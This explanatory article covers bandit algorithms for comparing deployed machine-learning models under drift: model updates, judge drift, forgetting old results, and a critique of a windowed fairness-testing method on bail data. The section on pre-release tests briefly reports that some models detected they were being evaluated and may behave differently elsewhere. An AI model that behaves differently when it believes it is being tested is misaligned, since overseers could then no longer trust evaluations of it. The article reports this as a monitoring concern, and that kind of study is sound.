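# Multi-armed bandits for assessing machine-learning models at run time when their performance drifts

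## Comparing models in use when their performance changes

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among several options, or arms, in which the chooser sees only the result of the chosen option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to spend coins on some that pay badly to find out which one pays best. William Thompson raised the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists later uses, from advertising to routing data across the internet.

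An organisation that runs several machine-learning models for the same job must choose one to answer each request. A bandit rule can make this choice, treating the models as arms. The rule is meant to give most users the better model while finding out which model that is. The standard theory assumes that each model's quality is constant. In use, quality often changes, so old results become misleading, and a model that gets little traffic produces few new ones.

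### Why test scores do not settle the matter

Most comparisons of models start from tests run before release. The organisation wants to know each model's run-time reliability, meaning how dependably it meets a stated standard (accuracy, say, or fairness) on live requests over time. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why pre-release tests are an inadequate guide to this. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out much of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently elsewhere. The report draws these points from three workshops and 87 papers. It is a good record of practitioners' concerns, but it doesn't measure how far test scores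 and live performance diverge.

Better tests could address some of these objections, but no test before release can cover what changes afterwards. Drift is any change over time that alters a model's expected score. It can occur in the inputs, the correct answers, the model or the scoring.

Inputs change when users send new kinds of requests, or the same kinds in new proportions. A model that handles short questions well will look worse once people start pasting in whole contracts, even though the model itself hasn't changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of measurement failures in AI systems, distinguishes this kind of drift from silent updates by a provider and from the loss of quality as prompts get longer.

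Right answers change when the world or the rules change. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, a support model that correctly answered "30 days" before the change will be wrong if it gives the same answer to the same question afterwards. Testing the model on new inputs won't reveal this unless someone also updates the answer key.

The model can change too, sometimes without the knowledge of the organisation that uses it. A team that retrains its own model knows when it changed, but a team that rents one through a provider's programming interface may not. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documentation of nine providers. They found that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Five of the nine providers document a way to pin requests to a fixed version, and only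 two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. Providers can also alter the system prompt, the safety filters or the numerical precision without changing the model's weights.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, and a new release under an old name need not be worse at any particular job. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises studies of how behaviour changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Users can be slow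 to notice such changes. *Evaluation Blindness* reports that developers worked out the March 2023 change in GPT-4 from forum posts about a week after it began, and that no production alert had gone off.

Drift in the scoring is perhaps the least obvious kind. Few organisations can pay people to mark every live answer, so many use a second language model as a judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that the scores can then change even when the answers do not. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same fixed pool of research proposals. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly made scores more lenient across the whole scale, by about a third of a standard deviation. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores landed on a single value, and 59% of the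 proposals in the top 30% changed. The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so reading the rationales would not have revealed the problem. This collapse may not occur with chatbot answers, and Zhang and Yang did not find it when the same two Mistral judges scored code reviews. If it did occur, a bandit that used the judge's scores as rewards would receive almost the same reward whichever model it tried.

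Even if nobody alters a judge, its agreement with the people it stands in for can decline as users, policies or the mix of cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift".

When scores fall, the team has to work out whether the model got worse or the judge got stricter. The method in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the current judge re-score, at regular intervals, some answers from a fixed set that people have already marked. Changes in the live models can't affect these answers, so if the judge's marks on them move, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, the method detected a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs, without ever attributing it to the system. A change to a stricter scoring prompt was harder because it also set off the alarm meant for the system, and the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

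A stricter judge, or a run of difficult requests, may lower every model's score by about the same amount. This is common drift, which moves all the expected scores alike and leaves their order unchanged. It is harmless to someone who only wants to know which model to use, but it may be the main concern for someone who has promised that nine out of ten answers will be right.

### The bandit and its measures of loss

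Suppose there are $K$ models and $T$ requests, which arrive one at a time. For request number $t$:

1. The rule picks one model, $a_t$.
2. That model answers, and the organisation records a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest case a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The rule updates its record for that model. The records of the other models stay as they were.

$\mu_t(k)$ is the expected reward of model $k$ at request $t$. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the model's current probability of being right. The rule can only estimate this value from results.

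*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts this bandit feedback with full feedback, where the result of every option is revealed. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. A team that sends a request to one model can't see how the others would have done unless it also does a shadow run, in which the other models answer the same request but the user doesn't see their answers. With full feedback, the rule doesn't need to try models just to learn how good they are, because every request gives a fair comparison of all of them. With bandit feedback, it has to divide requests between exploration (trying a model to learn how good it is) and exploitation (using the model that looks best so far). If a model changes while it isn't being used, the records won't show the change.

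The usual measure of a rule's performance is its regret, the reward it loses by comparison with always using the single model that is best over the whole period:

$$R(T) = \max_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(k) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t).$$

When expected rewards are fixed, the first term is simply $T$ times the best model's expected reward. If they move, the single best model can be a poor yardstick. Let A be right 90% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, and let B do the reverse. Either model alone scores 80%, while a rule that switched at the right moment would score 90%. Hence dynamic regret, which compares the rule at every request with whichever model is best at that request:

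$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \max_{k} \mu_t(k) - \mu_t(a_t) \Big].$$

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, note that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to $T$. A guarantee of low ordinary regret is therefore little evidence that a rule keeps up with change.

How well any rule can keep up depends on how much there is to keep up with, and the theory of non-stationary bandits, those whose expected rewards change over time, has two ways of putting a number on that. One is to count change points, the moments at which at least one model's expected reward jumps to a new level:

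$$\Upsilon_T = \#\{\, t < T : \mu_{t+1}(k) \neq \mu_t(k) \text{ for some } k \,\}.$$

Garivier and Moulines (2008), who call them breakpoints in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, assume that rewards hold steady between one such moment and the next. That suits a provider's update. It suits a slow shift in what users ask rather badly, because then every request is a change point. Besbes and colleagues instead cap the total movement with a variation budget $V_T$:

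$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{k} \big| \mu_{t+1}(k) - \mu_t(k) \big| \; \le \; V_T.$$

A model whose performance drops from 90% to 70% uses 0.2 units of the variation budget $V_T$, whether it drops in one step or slides steadily over a thousand requests. Besbes and colleagues proved that if $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, worst-case dynamic regret also grows in proportion to $T$, whatever rule is used to choose between models.

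Both measures count drift that affects all models equally. If a new judge lowers every model's score by 20 points at once, $\Upsilon_T$ rises by one and $V_T$ by 0.2, even though the same model is still best. Bounds stated in terms of $\Upsilon_T$ or $V_T$ can therefore make choosing a model look harder than it is.

### Three rules for fixed rewards

The standard rules all assume that each model's expected reward never changes. They differ in how they decide when to explore.

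Epsilon-greedy is the simplest. The designer chooses a small probability $\varepsilon$, and for each request:

1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the rule uses the model with the highest average reward so far.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, it picks one of the $K$ models at random.
3. It adds the result to the chosen model's average.

The leading model thus gets a share $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ of the traffic and each other model gets $\varepsilon/K$ (*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, 2014). If $\varepsilon$ is constant, the rule never explores less, however clear the evidence, and its guaranteed bound on regret grows linearly with the number of requests. Designers can therefore let $\varepsilon$ shrink. Slivkins gives a schedule of $(K \ln t / t)^{1/3}$, which for two models means exploring on 24% of requests around the thousandth and 3% around the millionth. This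 schedule depends on the number of requests so far and not on their results. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a faster schedule, in which $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but to set it the designer needs a good lower bound on the gap between the best model and the next, which is close to what the comparison is meant to find out.

UCB1, short for upper confidence bound, ties exploration to the evidence on each model:

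1. Try every model once.
2. For each model, compute an index: its average reward plus a bonus that reflects how little the rule knows about it.
3. Use the model with the highest index, update its record, and go back to the second step.

With $\bar{x}_k$ for the average of model $k$ and $n_k$ for the number of results behind it, the index at request $t$ is

$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}}.$$

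The constant 2 varies between versions, and Slivkins puts the total $T$ in place of $t$. The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from the true mean. In Slivkins's version, the average strays by more than the bonus with probability at most $2/T^4$. A model can rank first because its average is high or because it has few results, and either is a reason to try it.

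Exploration of a model falls off as its results accumulate because $n_k$ is in the denominator of the bonus. At the thousandth request, the bonus is 0.53 for a model with 50 results and 0.12 for one with 950. The logarithm slowly raises the bonus of a neglected model, so that it eventually gets another turn. Between the thousandth request and the millionth, the bonus rises by only 41% for a model that gets no new results. Slivkins's analysis implies that, apart from rare bad luck, UCB1 uses a model that trails the best by $\Delta$ at most about $8 \ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ requests. For a gap of five percentage points and a million requests, the limit is about 44,000 uses, or 4.4% of the traffic.

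Thompson sampling, the oldest of the three, keeps a probability distribution over each model's success rate. When rewards are 0 or 1 the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work as counts of successes and failures:

1. Start every model at $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which treats all success rates as equally likely.
2. For each request, draw one random value from each model's distribution.
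3. Use the model with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that model's $\alpha$ if it was right, or to its $\beta$ if it was wrong.

The mean of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and its spread narrows as the counts grow. The standard deviation is about ten percentage points for a model that was right 9 times out of 10, and about one percentage point for a model that was right 855 times out of 950. Once the models' distributions hardly overlap, an inferior model almost never produces the highest draw, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

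*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares the rules on a case with three options. Long records put the first option's success rate at about 0.6 and the second's at about 0.4, while a handful of trials puts the third's at about 0.4 as well. A greedy rule would stay with the first option and very likely never learn whether the third is better. Epsilon-greedy would give the second option as many exploratory trials as the third, even though the second has practically no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the records, which is about 0.82 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third.

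### When the leader gets worse

All of this economy rests on the premise that a result from last month is as good a guide to the present as one from this morning. Take two models under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that the leader gets 95% of the traffic. After 1,000 requests model A has answered 950 and got 90% of them right, or 855. Model B has answered 50, and the rule estimates it at 85%, which happens to be correct. Then an update takes A down to 70%. B is now better by 15 points, but the rule compares overall averages, and after $m$ further requests A's average is about

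$$\frac{855 + 0.7\,m}{950 + m}.$$

This drops below 0.85 only when $m$ exceeds $47.5/0.15$, which takes about 317 more requests to A. A is 15 percentage points more likely than B to be wrong on each of them, so using A causes roughly 48 extra errors before the rule switches to B.

The 48 extra errors do not depend on how far A's accuracy falls. Before the update, A had given $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$ more correct answers than B would have, and it keeps the lead until its extra errors cancel that surplus. A steeper fall cancels it in fewer requests. A fall to 80% would produce the same number of extra errors over 950 requests, which would make the decline harder to spot. A longer good record increases both the delay and the number of extra errors. Had A served 9,500 requests at 90%, the delay would be about 3,170 requests, with 475 extra errors.

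Ordinary regret does not capture this episode. A averages 85% over its 1,267 requests, the same as B, so a rule that used A throughout has almost no ordinary regret, but its dynamic regret is the full 48.

The reverse case, in which the less-used model improves, can cause as many extra errors. Suppose A stays at 90% and B rises from 85% to 95%. B needs about 50 more results before its average overtakes A's, which takes about 1,000 requests if B gets 5% of the traffic. Meanwhile, A answers the other 950 requests with accuracy five points lower than B's, which again leads to about 48 extra errors.

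UCB1 and Thompson sampling would handle these records better, because both account for the uncertainty left by only 50 results on B. UCB1 would turn to B at once, and Thompson sampling would send it about one request in ten. This helps early on, but once both models have long records, the bonuses are small and the distributions narrow, and A's old successes keep it in use just as they do under epsilon-greedy. Garivier and Moulines proved more generally that any rule whose regret grows only logarithmically when rewards are fixed must, once change points occur, have regret (against the best model at each moment) of order at least $T/\log T$, which is nearly proportional to the number of requests. To keep regret logarithmic when rewards are fixed, a rule can try an inferior model only about $\log T$ times in $T$ requests, so the stretches between trials are very long, and the model can improve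 during one of them without the rule detecting it.

Discarding old results keeps an estimate of a model's performance current but makes it noisier. Keeping them makes the estimate more precise, but the model may have changed since they were recorded. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an average over the last 100 results has a standard error of three percentage points, which is large when the gap being measured is five points.

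Four approaches to the problem differ in what they treat as the main difficulty. Testing the candidates in successive windows assumes that any result soon goes out of date, so the comparison must be repeated at intervals. Giving less weight to old results addresses the way those results keep a model's average high after the model has changed. Detecting a change and starting again treats the record as reliable up to some moment, and the hard part is finding that moment quickly without false alarms. Fixed random assignment and shadow runs address the bandit's own choices, which send the less favoured models too little traffic to show whether they have changed.

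## Testing the candidates in successive windows

In *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2025), Marco Anisetti, Claudio Ardagna, Nicola Bena, Ernesto Damiani and Paolo Panero, a group centred on the University of Milan, describe a method for repeatedly comparing models while they are in use. The application has a pool of trained models, one of which serves users. A bandit tests the pool on a stretch of live requests, called a window, and closes the window when one model is clearly enough ahead. That model goes into service and the next window opens.

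The tests assess non-functional properties such as fairness, privacy and explainability, which describe how a model does its job rather than what the job is. The group argues that keeping these properties stable matters more than peak accuracy. A court that uses a model to suggest bail, for example, might well accept a slightly less accurate model if it treats men and women alike. The group also argues that when a model's behaviour deteriorates, replacing it takes fewer resources than retraining it, because the substitute already exists.

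Three of the five also worked on *AI Impermanence*, a study by Brecker, Lins and colleagues of why one assessment is not enough. It uses interviews with experts from industry and academia to identify eight ways changes in AI systems threaten the reliability of assessments. One is that systems that keep learning need continual reassessment.

Replacing a model helps only while some model in the pool still performs well. If drift degrades every model in the pool, the bandit will keep selecting a best model even though none performs adequately.

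### Pass or fail for each prediction

Bena (2024), in *New Paper Accepted*, traces the method to two papers from 2020. In one of these, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Non-Functional Property Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, used a bandit to compare models before release, and most of the later machinery is already there. The bandit needs a score function, which turns one prediction into a number, and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. For fairness in bail decisions, a single test goes like this:

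1. Thompson sampling picks a model, with a Beta distribution for each model's pass rate.
2. The program copies the next person's record once for every combination of race and gender and leaves the other details alone.
3. The chosen model predicts bail for every copy, and the score is the variance of these predictions.
4. A variance below 200 counts as a pass and adds 1 to the model's $\alpha$. Anything else adds 1 to its $\beta$.

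A variance of 200 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 dollars, so the test is strict. One model set bail for a 31-year-old at 10,000 dollars for every female copy and 500,000 dollars for every male copy, which gives a variance of about 60 billion.

This score is useful at run time because it doesn't require the correct answer, so nobody has to wait for the outcome of a trial or pay an expert to mark the prediction. Its formula is also fixed, so it can't become stricter or more lenient, as a language model acting as judge can.

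The score function has weaknesses as a measure of fairness, though. It ignores the size of a gap. Another model set bail at 1,650,000 dollars for Black defendants and 1,700,000 for everyone else, and that gap of 50,000 dollars counts as one failure, just like the gap of 490,000 dollars between men and women. A model that never reads the race and gender columns would also pass every time, even if it discriminated through other details that correlate with race, perhaps the type of offence or the place of detention. Anisetti and colleagues mention "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use protected attributes, and report that the field now considers it naive.

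The 2020 paper lists thirteen non-functional properties, including fairness, and leaves the score functions for the others to future work. Some would be awkward to use as rewards. Modularity, for example, depends on how a model is built and doesn't vary between requests, so a bandit can't learn about it from live traffic. In later work by the same group, *ML Assurance in 6G-Enabled Edge-Cloud Continuum Workflows* (2025) adapts the definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability to machine-learning models and includes an experiment on integrity.

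For the 2020 experiment, Anisetti and colleagues trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbours model (which predicts from the most similar past cases) and a naive Bayes classifier (which weighs each detail as if it were independent of the rest) on records of people awaiting trial in Connecticut's prisons. On the full test set of 986,977 rows, the bandit tested naive Bayes 1,331 times, nearest neighbours 61 times and the tree 9 times before it stopped. With only 50 rows, the counts were 23, 17 and 10, and no clear winner emerged.

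The run on the full test set and another on 114,135 rows both ended after exactly 1,401 tests. The paper attributes the early finish to its stopping rule, but the identical totals suggest that the program's minimum number of tests, presumably 1,400, determined the length of both runs. If so, the stopping rule was satisfied earlier, and the experiment doesn't show how many tests the rule needs.

In the later method, as Bena describes it, a single selected model makes the application's predictions, and the bandit evaluates the pool of models on execution traces, which are records of live inputs and predictions. Trying a bad model therefore wastes some computing time but doesn't cause an unfair bail decision. This mostly removes the usual reason for using a bandit, which is to limit the harm that exploration does to users.

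The bandit's remaining advantage is that it saves computation, but the saving was small in the 2020 experiment. Each test took about 0.07 seconds on a laptop. Testing all three models on all 1,401 rows would have taken five minutes at most, compared with about 100 seconds for the bandit, and would have given each model an equally long record on the same cases. The saving would matter more with large models, since every fairness test here requires ten predictions.

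### When to close a window

The stopping rule comes from Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*. It estimates the value remaining in the experiment: how much reward per request the experimenter might lose by stopping now and keeping the current leader. The calculation uses the same Beta distributions as Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a random pass rate $\theta_k$ for every model $k$, and repeat this many times. Write $\theta_k^{(g)}$ for the rate of model $k$ in draw $g$.
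2. Take as leader, $\ell$, the model that comes out highest in the most draws.
3. For each draw, compute how far the leader falls short of the best model in that draw, as a fraction of the leader's own rate:

$$\rho^{(g)} = \frac{\max_k \theta_k^{(g)} - \theta_\ell^{(g)}}{\theta_\ell^{(g)}}.$$

4. Stop if the 95th percentile of these values is below 0.01.

In every draw that the leader wins, $\rho$ is zero. A window can therefore close because the leader wins at least 95% of the draws, or because any rival that might be better would probably be better by less than 1%. Suppose the leader has $\alpha = 900$ and $\beta = 100$, and its only rival has $\alpha = 43$ and $\beta = 7$. The rival's estimated pass rate is four points lower, but with so few results it could easily be the better model. The 95th percentile of $\rho$ is between 3% and 4%, so testing has to continue. If the rival's rate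 stayed at 86%, the rule would be satisfied once the rival had about 135 results.

The Milan group's version appears to contain an error. The 2020 pseudocode computes the shortfall as a fraction of the leader's rate, as Scott does, but then compares it with 0.01 times the leader's estimated pass rate instead of with 0.01. The 2025 paper prints the rule in the same form. Multiplying the threshold by the pass rate would be right if the shortfall were in percentage points, but here the shortfall is already relative to that rate. If the leader's pass rate is $v$, Scott's rule tolerates an absolute shortfall of $0.01v$, while the printed rule tolerates only $0.01v^2$.

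The slip makes no difference if the leader wins 95% of the draws, because the 95th percentile is then zero under either version. It matters when models are nearly tied. Two models that both pass 90% of the time, tested equally often, would need about 6,000 tests each to count as equivalent under Scott's rule, and about 7,400 under the printed rule. If both pass only half the time, the figures are about 54,000 and 216,000. The printed rule is therefore more cautious, especially when every model is doing badly, so a drop in performance across the whole pool could greatly lengthen the next window.

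Another feature of the program has the opposite effect and can close a window too early. The program estimates the percentile from only 100 simulated draws and repeats the check after every test. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of being the best model, which isn't enough to stop. In about 6% of checks it will win 95 or more of the 100 draws by luck, and the window will close. Over twenty successive tests with the evidence unchanged, the chance of this happening at least once is about 70%. Using thousands of draws per check would prevent most of these early closings with little extra computation.

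Even a correct version of the rule makes mistakes. Scott simulated two web pages that led to a purchase or sign-up 0.1% and 0.11% of the time, and ended each run when the value remaining fell below 1%. The rates never changed, and the difference between them was deliberately tiny. The bandit picked the better page in 84 of 100 runs. That may be acceptable for a single experiment with so little at stake, but a method that runs one experiment after another will keep making such errors, and each one can look as if a model had changed.

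### Memory and early substitution

The 2025 method carries some evidence from each window into the next so that the bandit doesn't have to relearn large and lasting differences between models. At the start of a new window, it multiplies each model's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a fraction $\delta$ that the operator chooses, but doesn't let either parameter fall below 1. With $\delta$ at 10%, a model with $\alpha = 110$ and $\beta = 2$ starts the next window with $\alpha = 11$ and $\beta = 1$.

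The memory shortens the delay after a change. In the earlier example, model A's average took about 317 requests after the update to fall below model B's. If a window had closed just before the update, with 10% memory, A would have carried over the weight of only 95 results instead of 950, and its average would have fallen below B's after about 32 requests. The delay would be 16 requests with 5% memory and 79 with 25%. This is the favourable case, because the bandit discounts old results only at the boundary between windows. When a model changes halfway through a window, all the results recorded since the window opened still count in full.

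The minimum value of 1 lowers the estimated pass rate of the model in the group's example from 98% to 92%, even though the model has failed no new tests. It also erases short records. With 5% memory, any model whose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 20 or less goes back to 1 and 1, which represent no knowledge of its pass rate. Because Thompson sampling gives most of its tests to the leader, the memory mainly preserves the leader's record and discards the short records of the other models. This at least ensures that the others get some fresh tests.

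Early substitution handles cases where a model fails badly before a window closes. The method tracks an assurance level, a running indication of how well the model in service supports the property. If this level drops by more than a set threshold, the application immediately replaces the model with another chosen using the pool's ranking.

When the leading model fails, the application depends on the models just below it, where the ranking is least reliable. In the 2020 run, the bandit had 1,331 results on the winner but only 61 and 9 on the two models that would have had to replace it. The averages of the less favoured models also tend to be biased, since a run of bad luck stops the bandit from testing a model again.

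### Changes that come and go

A window that closes as soon as there is enough evidence can be too short to be representative. Scott gives the example of a shop whose customers browse during the week and buy at the weekend. Version A does slightly better on weekdays and version B much better at weekends, but on a busy site the experiment may end before Saturday with A as the winner. Scott notes that conventional tests can have the same problem, but that bandits are more prone to it because they finish sooner.

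*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) proves a theorem about a case with two arms whose order reverses at regular intervals. One arm remains better on average, but the other is better for half of each cycle. Any responsive monitor whose memory is shorter than half a cycle adopts the wrong arm with at least some fixed probability, while a rule that averages over a full cycle never does.

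"Wrong" here means worse on average over the cycle. A rule that followed the swings without delay would do better than either model alone, but testing in windows involves a delay, because each window's result determines which model is used in the following period. Suppose that A leads by 40 points during the day and trails by 20 at night, and that each window covers one day or one night. The application then uses A at night and B during the day, so it always uses the worse model and loses an average of 30 points. Using A all the time would lose an average of 10. Early substitution might reduce the loss, and windows of irregular length would rarely line up so badly, but an operator who suspects a daily or weekly pattern would do well to keep each window open for at least one full cycle.

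### The bail experiment

The group tested the full method on the Connecticut records again, this time with five naive Bayes models and ten test sets. The application changed models 34 times on average with 5% memory, 20 times with 10%, and 16 times with 25%. However, the cumulative residual error, which the experiment used to measure the drawback of remembering, rose by about half, from 163.67 at 5% memory to 243.63 at 25%.

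*Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* measures the residual error against the same bandit without memory, not against the model that was truly fairest at the time. A version with less memory behaves more like this baseline, so the error would tend to rise with memory even if memory improved the choices. The results show that memory changes which model the bandit selects, but not whether the selection gets better or worse. They therefore don't support treating a small memory as fairer but less stable.

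The results also can't show whether the 34 changes were justified. The researchers didn't deliberately degrade any of the models, so there was no known point at which a change was due. All five were naive Bayes models doing the same job, and the method assumes that the models in the pool have similar properties. Similar models produce near-ties, in which luck in the simulated draws is most likely to decide a window. Some changes may have followed real differences between one stretch of records and the next, while others may have been the bandit switching between models that were equally fair. The drop from 34 changes to 16 fits both explanations, because extra memory would suppress chance changes as readily as it would delay justified ones.

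If the application switches models unnecessarily between two hearings, people in the same circumstances may get different bail. The score function can't detect this because it compares one model's predictions on altered copies of one record. Yet similar treatment for similar people is one of the standard definitions of fairness, and it appears in the group's own 2020 paper. If the aim is stable behaviour, each switch should carry a penalty.

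Connecticut publishes a new list of detainees every day, so somebody who spends two months awaiting trial appears about sixty times, with nearly the same details each time. Each row counts as new evidence when the bandit updates its Beta distributions. If many rows concern the same people, these distributions will be too narrow and the windows will close too soon.

The results for early substitution are better. According to the paper, 89% of the early substitutions were relevant, and in 93% of those the application chose the right replacement. About 83% were therefore both relevant and correctly carried out, which is encouraging given how little information the bandit has about the models below the leader. However, this figure covers only the substitutions that took place. An operator would also want to know how often the application kept a model that had deteriorated, but counting those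 cases requires knowing when each model really got worse.

*Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) builds a simulation from the Open Bandit Dataset, a log of clicks on 80 promoted items. Each item is an arm, and when the bandit picks it, the simulator draws a click or a non-click at random from that item's real history. At a preset step, an abrupt "swap" changes the true expected rewards of some arms. The experimenters know these rewards before and after the swap, so they can measure exactly how long a rule takes to respond and how much reward it loses in the meantime.

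The same test would work on the bail models. An experimenter could swap the predictions of the leading model and a worse one after, say, the ten-thousandth record, and count the records until the application switched models. A second run with no swap would give the rate of needless switches. A third run could lower every model's pass rate equally, to see whether the windows become as long as the printed stopping rule implies. Since the score can be computed without correct answers, the experimenter could also score all five models on every record and use the one that is actually fairest as the benchmark.

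The group doesn't seem to have published such a test, judging by the titles in Bena's list of papers up to December 2025. For applications that use large language models, the group has used a different method. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) represent the behaviour they want to certify as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points, and use it to guide the collection of evidence. Other researchers have used bandits on changing data for a related purpose. In *On-the-Fly Learning of Adaptive Strategies with Bandit Algorithms* (2021), the arms are strategies for adapting a model to a stream of new data, so the bandit chooses how to update a model rather than which model to replace it with. That work doesn't show how quickly the Milan method would replace a model that had really become less fair.

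## Giving less weight to old results

Testing in windows discounts old results only when a new window opens. A rule can instead reduce the weight of every result steadily as it ages. This takes almost no computation and needs no alarm to detect changes. It therefore suits gradual drift, such as a model's accuracy sliding from 90% to 70% over a month, where there is no single moment of change to detect. The drawback is that results lose weight just as fast when performance is stable, so models must be retested to replace results that were still valid.

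### Discounts and windows

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB in 2006. Garivier and Moulines analysed it and added a second rule, sliding-window UCB. Like UCB1, both rules rank models by an average plus a bonus that is larger for models with less evidence, but discounted UCB gives old results less weight and sliding-window UCB drops them.

Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, each time a request arrives. A result that is $j$ requests old therefore has weight $\gamma^j$. The rule stores two numbers for each model $k$, a weighted count of results $N_k$ and a weighted sum of rewards $S_k$. After trying every model once, it does the following for each request:

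1. Compute each model's index,

$$\frac{S_k}{N_k} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln n}{N_k}}, \qquad n = \sum_j N_j.$$

2. Use the model with the highest index.
3. Multiply every $N_k$ and $S_k$ by $\gamma$. Then add 1 to the chosen model's $N_k$ and its reward to its $S_k$.

The constant $\xi$ controls how much the rule explores, and the theory requires it to exceed one half. If $\gamma = 1$, old results keep their full weight and the rule is a version of UCB1. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights of all past results add up to at most 100, so the rule has a memory of very roughly 100 requests.

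Sliding-window UCB makes a sharp cut instead. It counts the last $\tau$ requests in full and ignores everything older. With $\bar{x}_k$ and $n_k$ for model $k$'s average and number of results within the window, its index is

$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln \min(t,\tau)}{n_k}}.$$

This rule has to store the last $\tau$ choices and rewards so that it can subtract each one as it leaves the window. Neither rule takes longer per request as the memory gets longer.

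Both rules soon send traffic to a model that has been getting none. Under discounted UCB with $\gamma = 0.99$, an unused model's $N_k$ halves every 69 requests, and each halving raises its bonus by 41%. Under UCB1, an unused model's bonus takes from the thousandth request to the millionth to grow by that much.

Thompson sampling can give less weight to old results in the same two ways. The discounted version keeps counts of each model's successes and failures. At every request, it multiplies all the counts by $\gamma$, adds the new result, and draws from Beta distributions whose parameters are the counts plus 1. While a model is unused, its distribution widens until all success rates look equally likely again. The sliding-window version counts only the successes and failures among the last $\tau$ requests. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) list both among six variants of Thompson sampling for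 changing rewards in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. The Milan group's memory also reduces the counts, but in one step when a window opens. Cutting them to 10% has the same effect on old results as 229 requests at a discount of 0.99. ParetoBandit, a bandit that routes requests among language models, also discounts old results.

### Speed and false switches

In the earlier example, epsilon-greedy had averages of 90% for model A and 85% for model B when A's accuracy fell to 70%. Overall averages kept A in the lead for about 317 further requests. If the rule averages over the last 100 requests only, or uses a discount of 0.99, A's average after $m$ further requests is about

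$$0.9 - 0.2\,\frac{m}{100} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.99^{m}.$$

The first drops below 0.85 after 26 requests and the second after 29. A makes about four extra errors in that time instead of 48, and it no longer matters whether its good record contained 950 results or 9,500.

These figures are expected averages, and averages of only a few results are noisy. The standard error of A's average is about three percentage points with the window and just over two with a discount of 0.99, because older results still carry some weight. That weight also makes the discounted average slower to adjust. It needs about 300 requests to come within one point of A's new accuracy, whereas the window contains only new results after 100.

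B's record is a much bigger problem because, with 5% of the traffic, B has only about five results in the window, and their average has a standard error of 16 points. A model that is right 85% of the time gets all five right 44% of the time, so B will often appear to beat A before anything has changed. The same model gets three or fewer right about 16% of the time, and an average of 60% or less would keep B behind A even after the window contained only A's new, worse results.

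A single false switch does little harm here. Once B leads, it gets most of the traffic, and about ten more results are enough to pull its average back below 90%. Using B for ten requests causes half an extra error on average. But false switches recur for as long as the models stay in use, while a short memory helps only when their order reverses.

When the models do change places, though, forgetting old results helps a lot. A rule that uses overall averages keeps choosing A until it has lost A's whole earlier surplus of 47.5 correct answers, so it ends up no better off than if it had used B all along. A rule with a short memory loses only about four correct answers after the change, so it could have needlessly used B for some 870 of the first 1,000 requests and still matched the rule that uses overall averages. Whether forgetting is worthwhile therefore depends more on whether the models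 ever change places than on how finely the memory is tuned.

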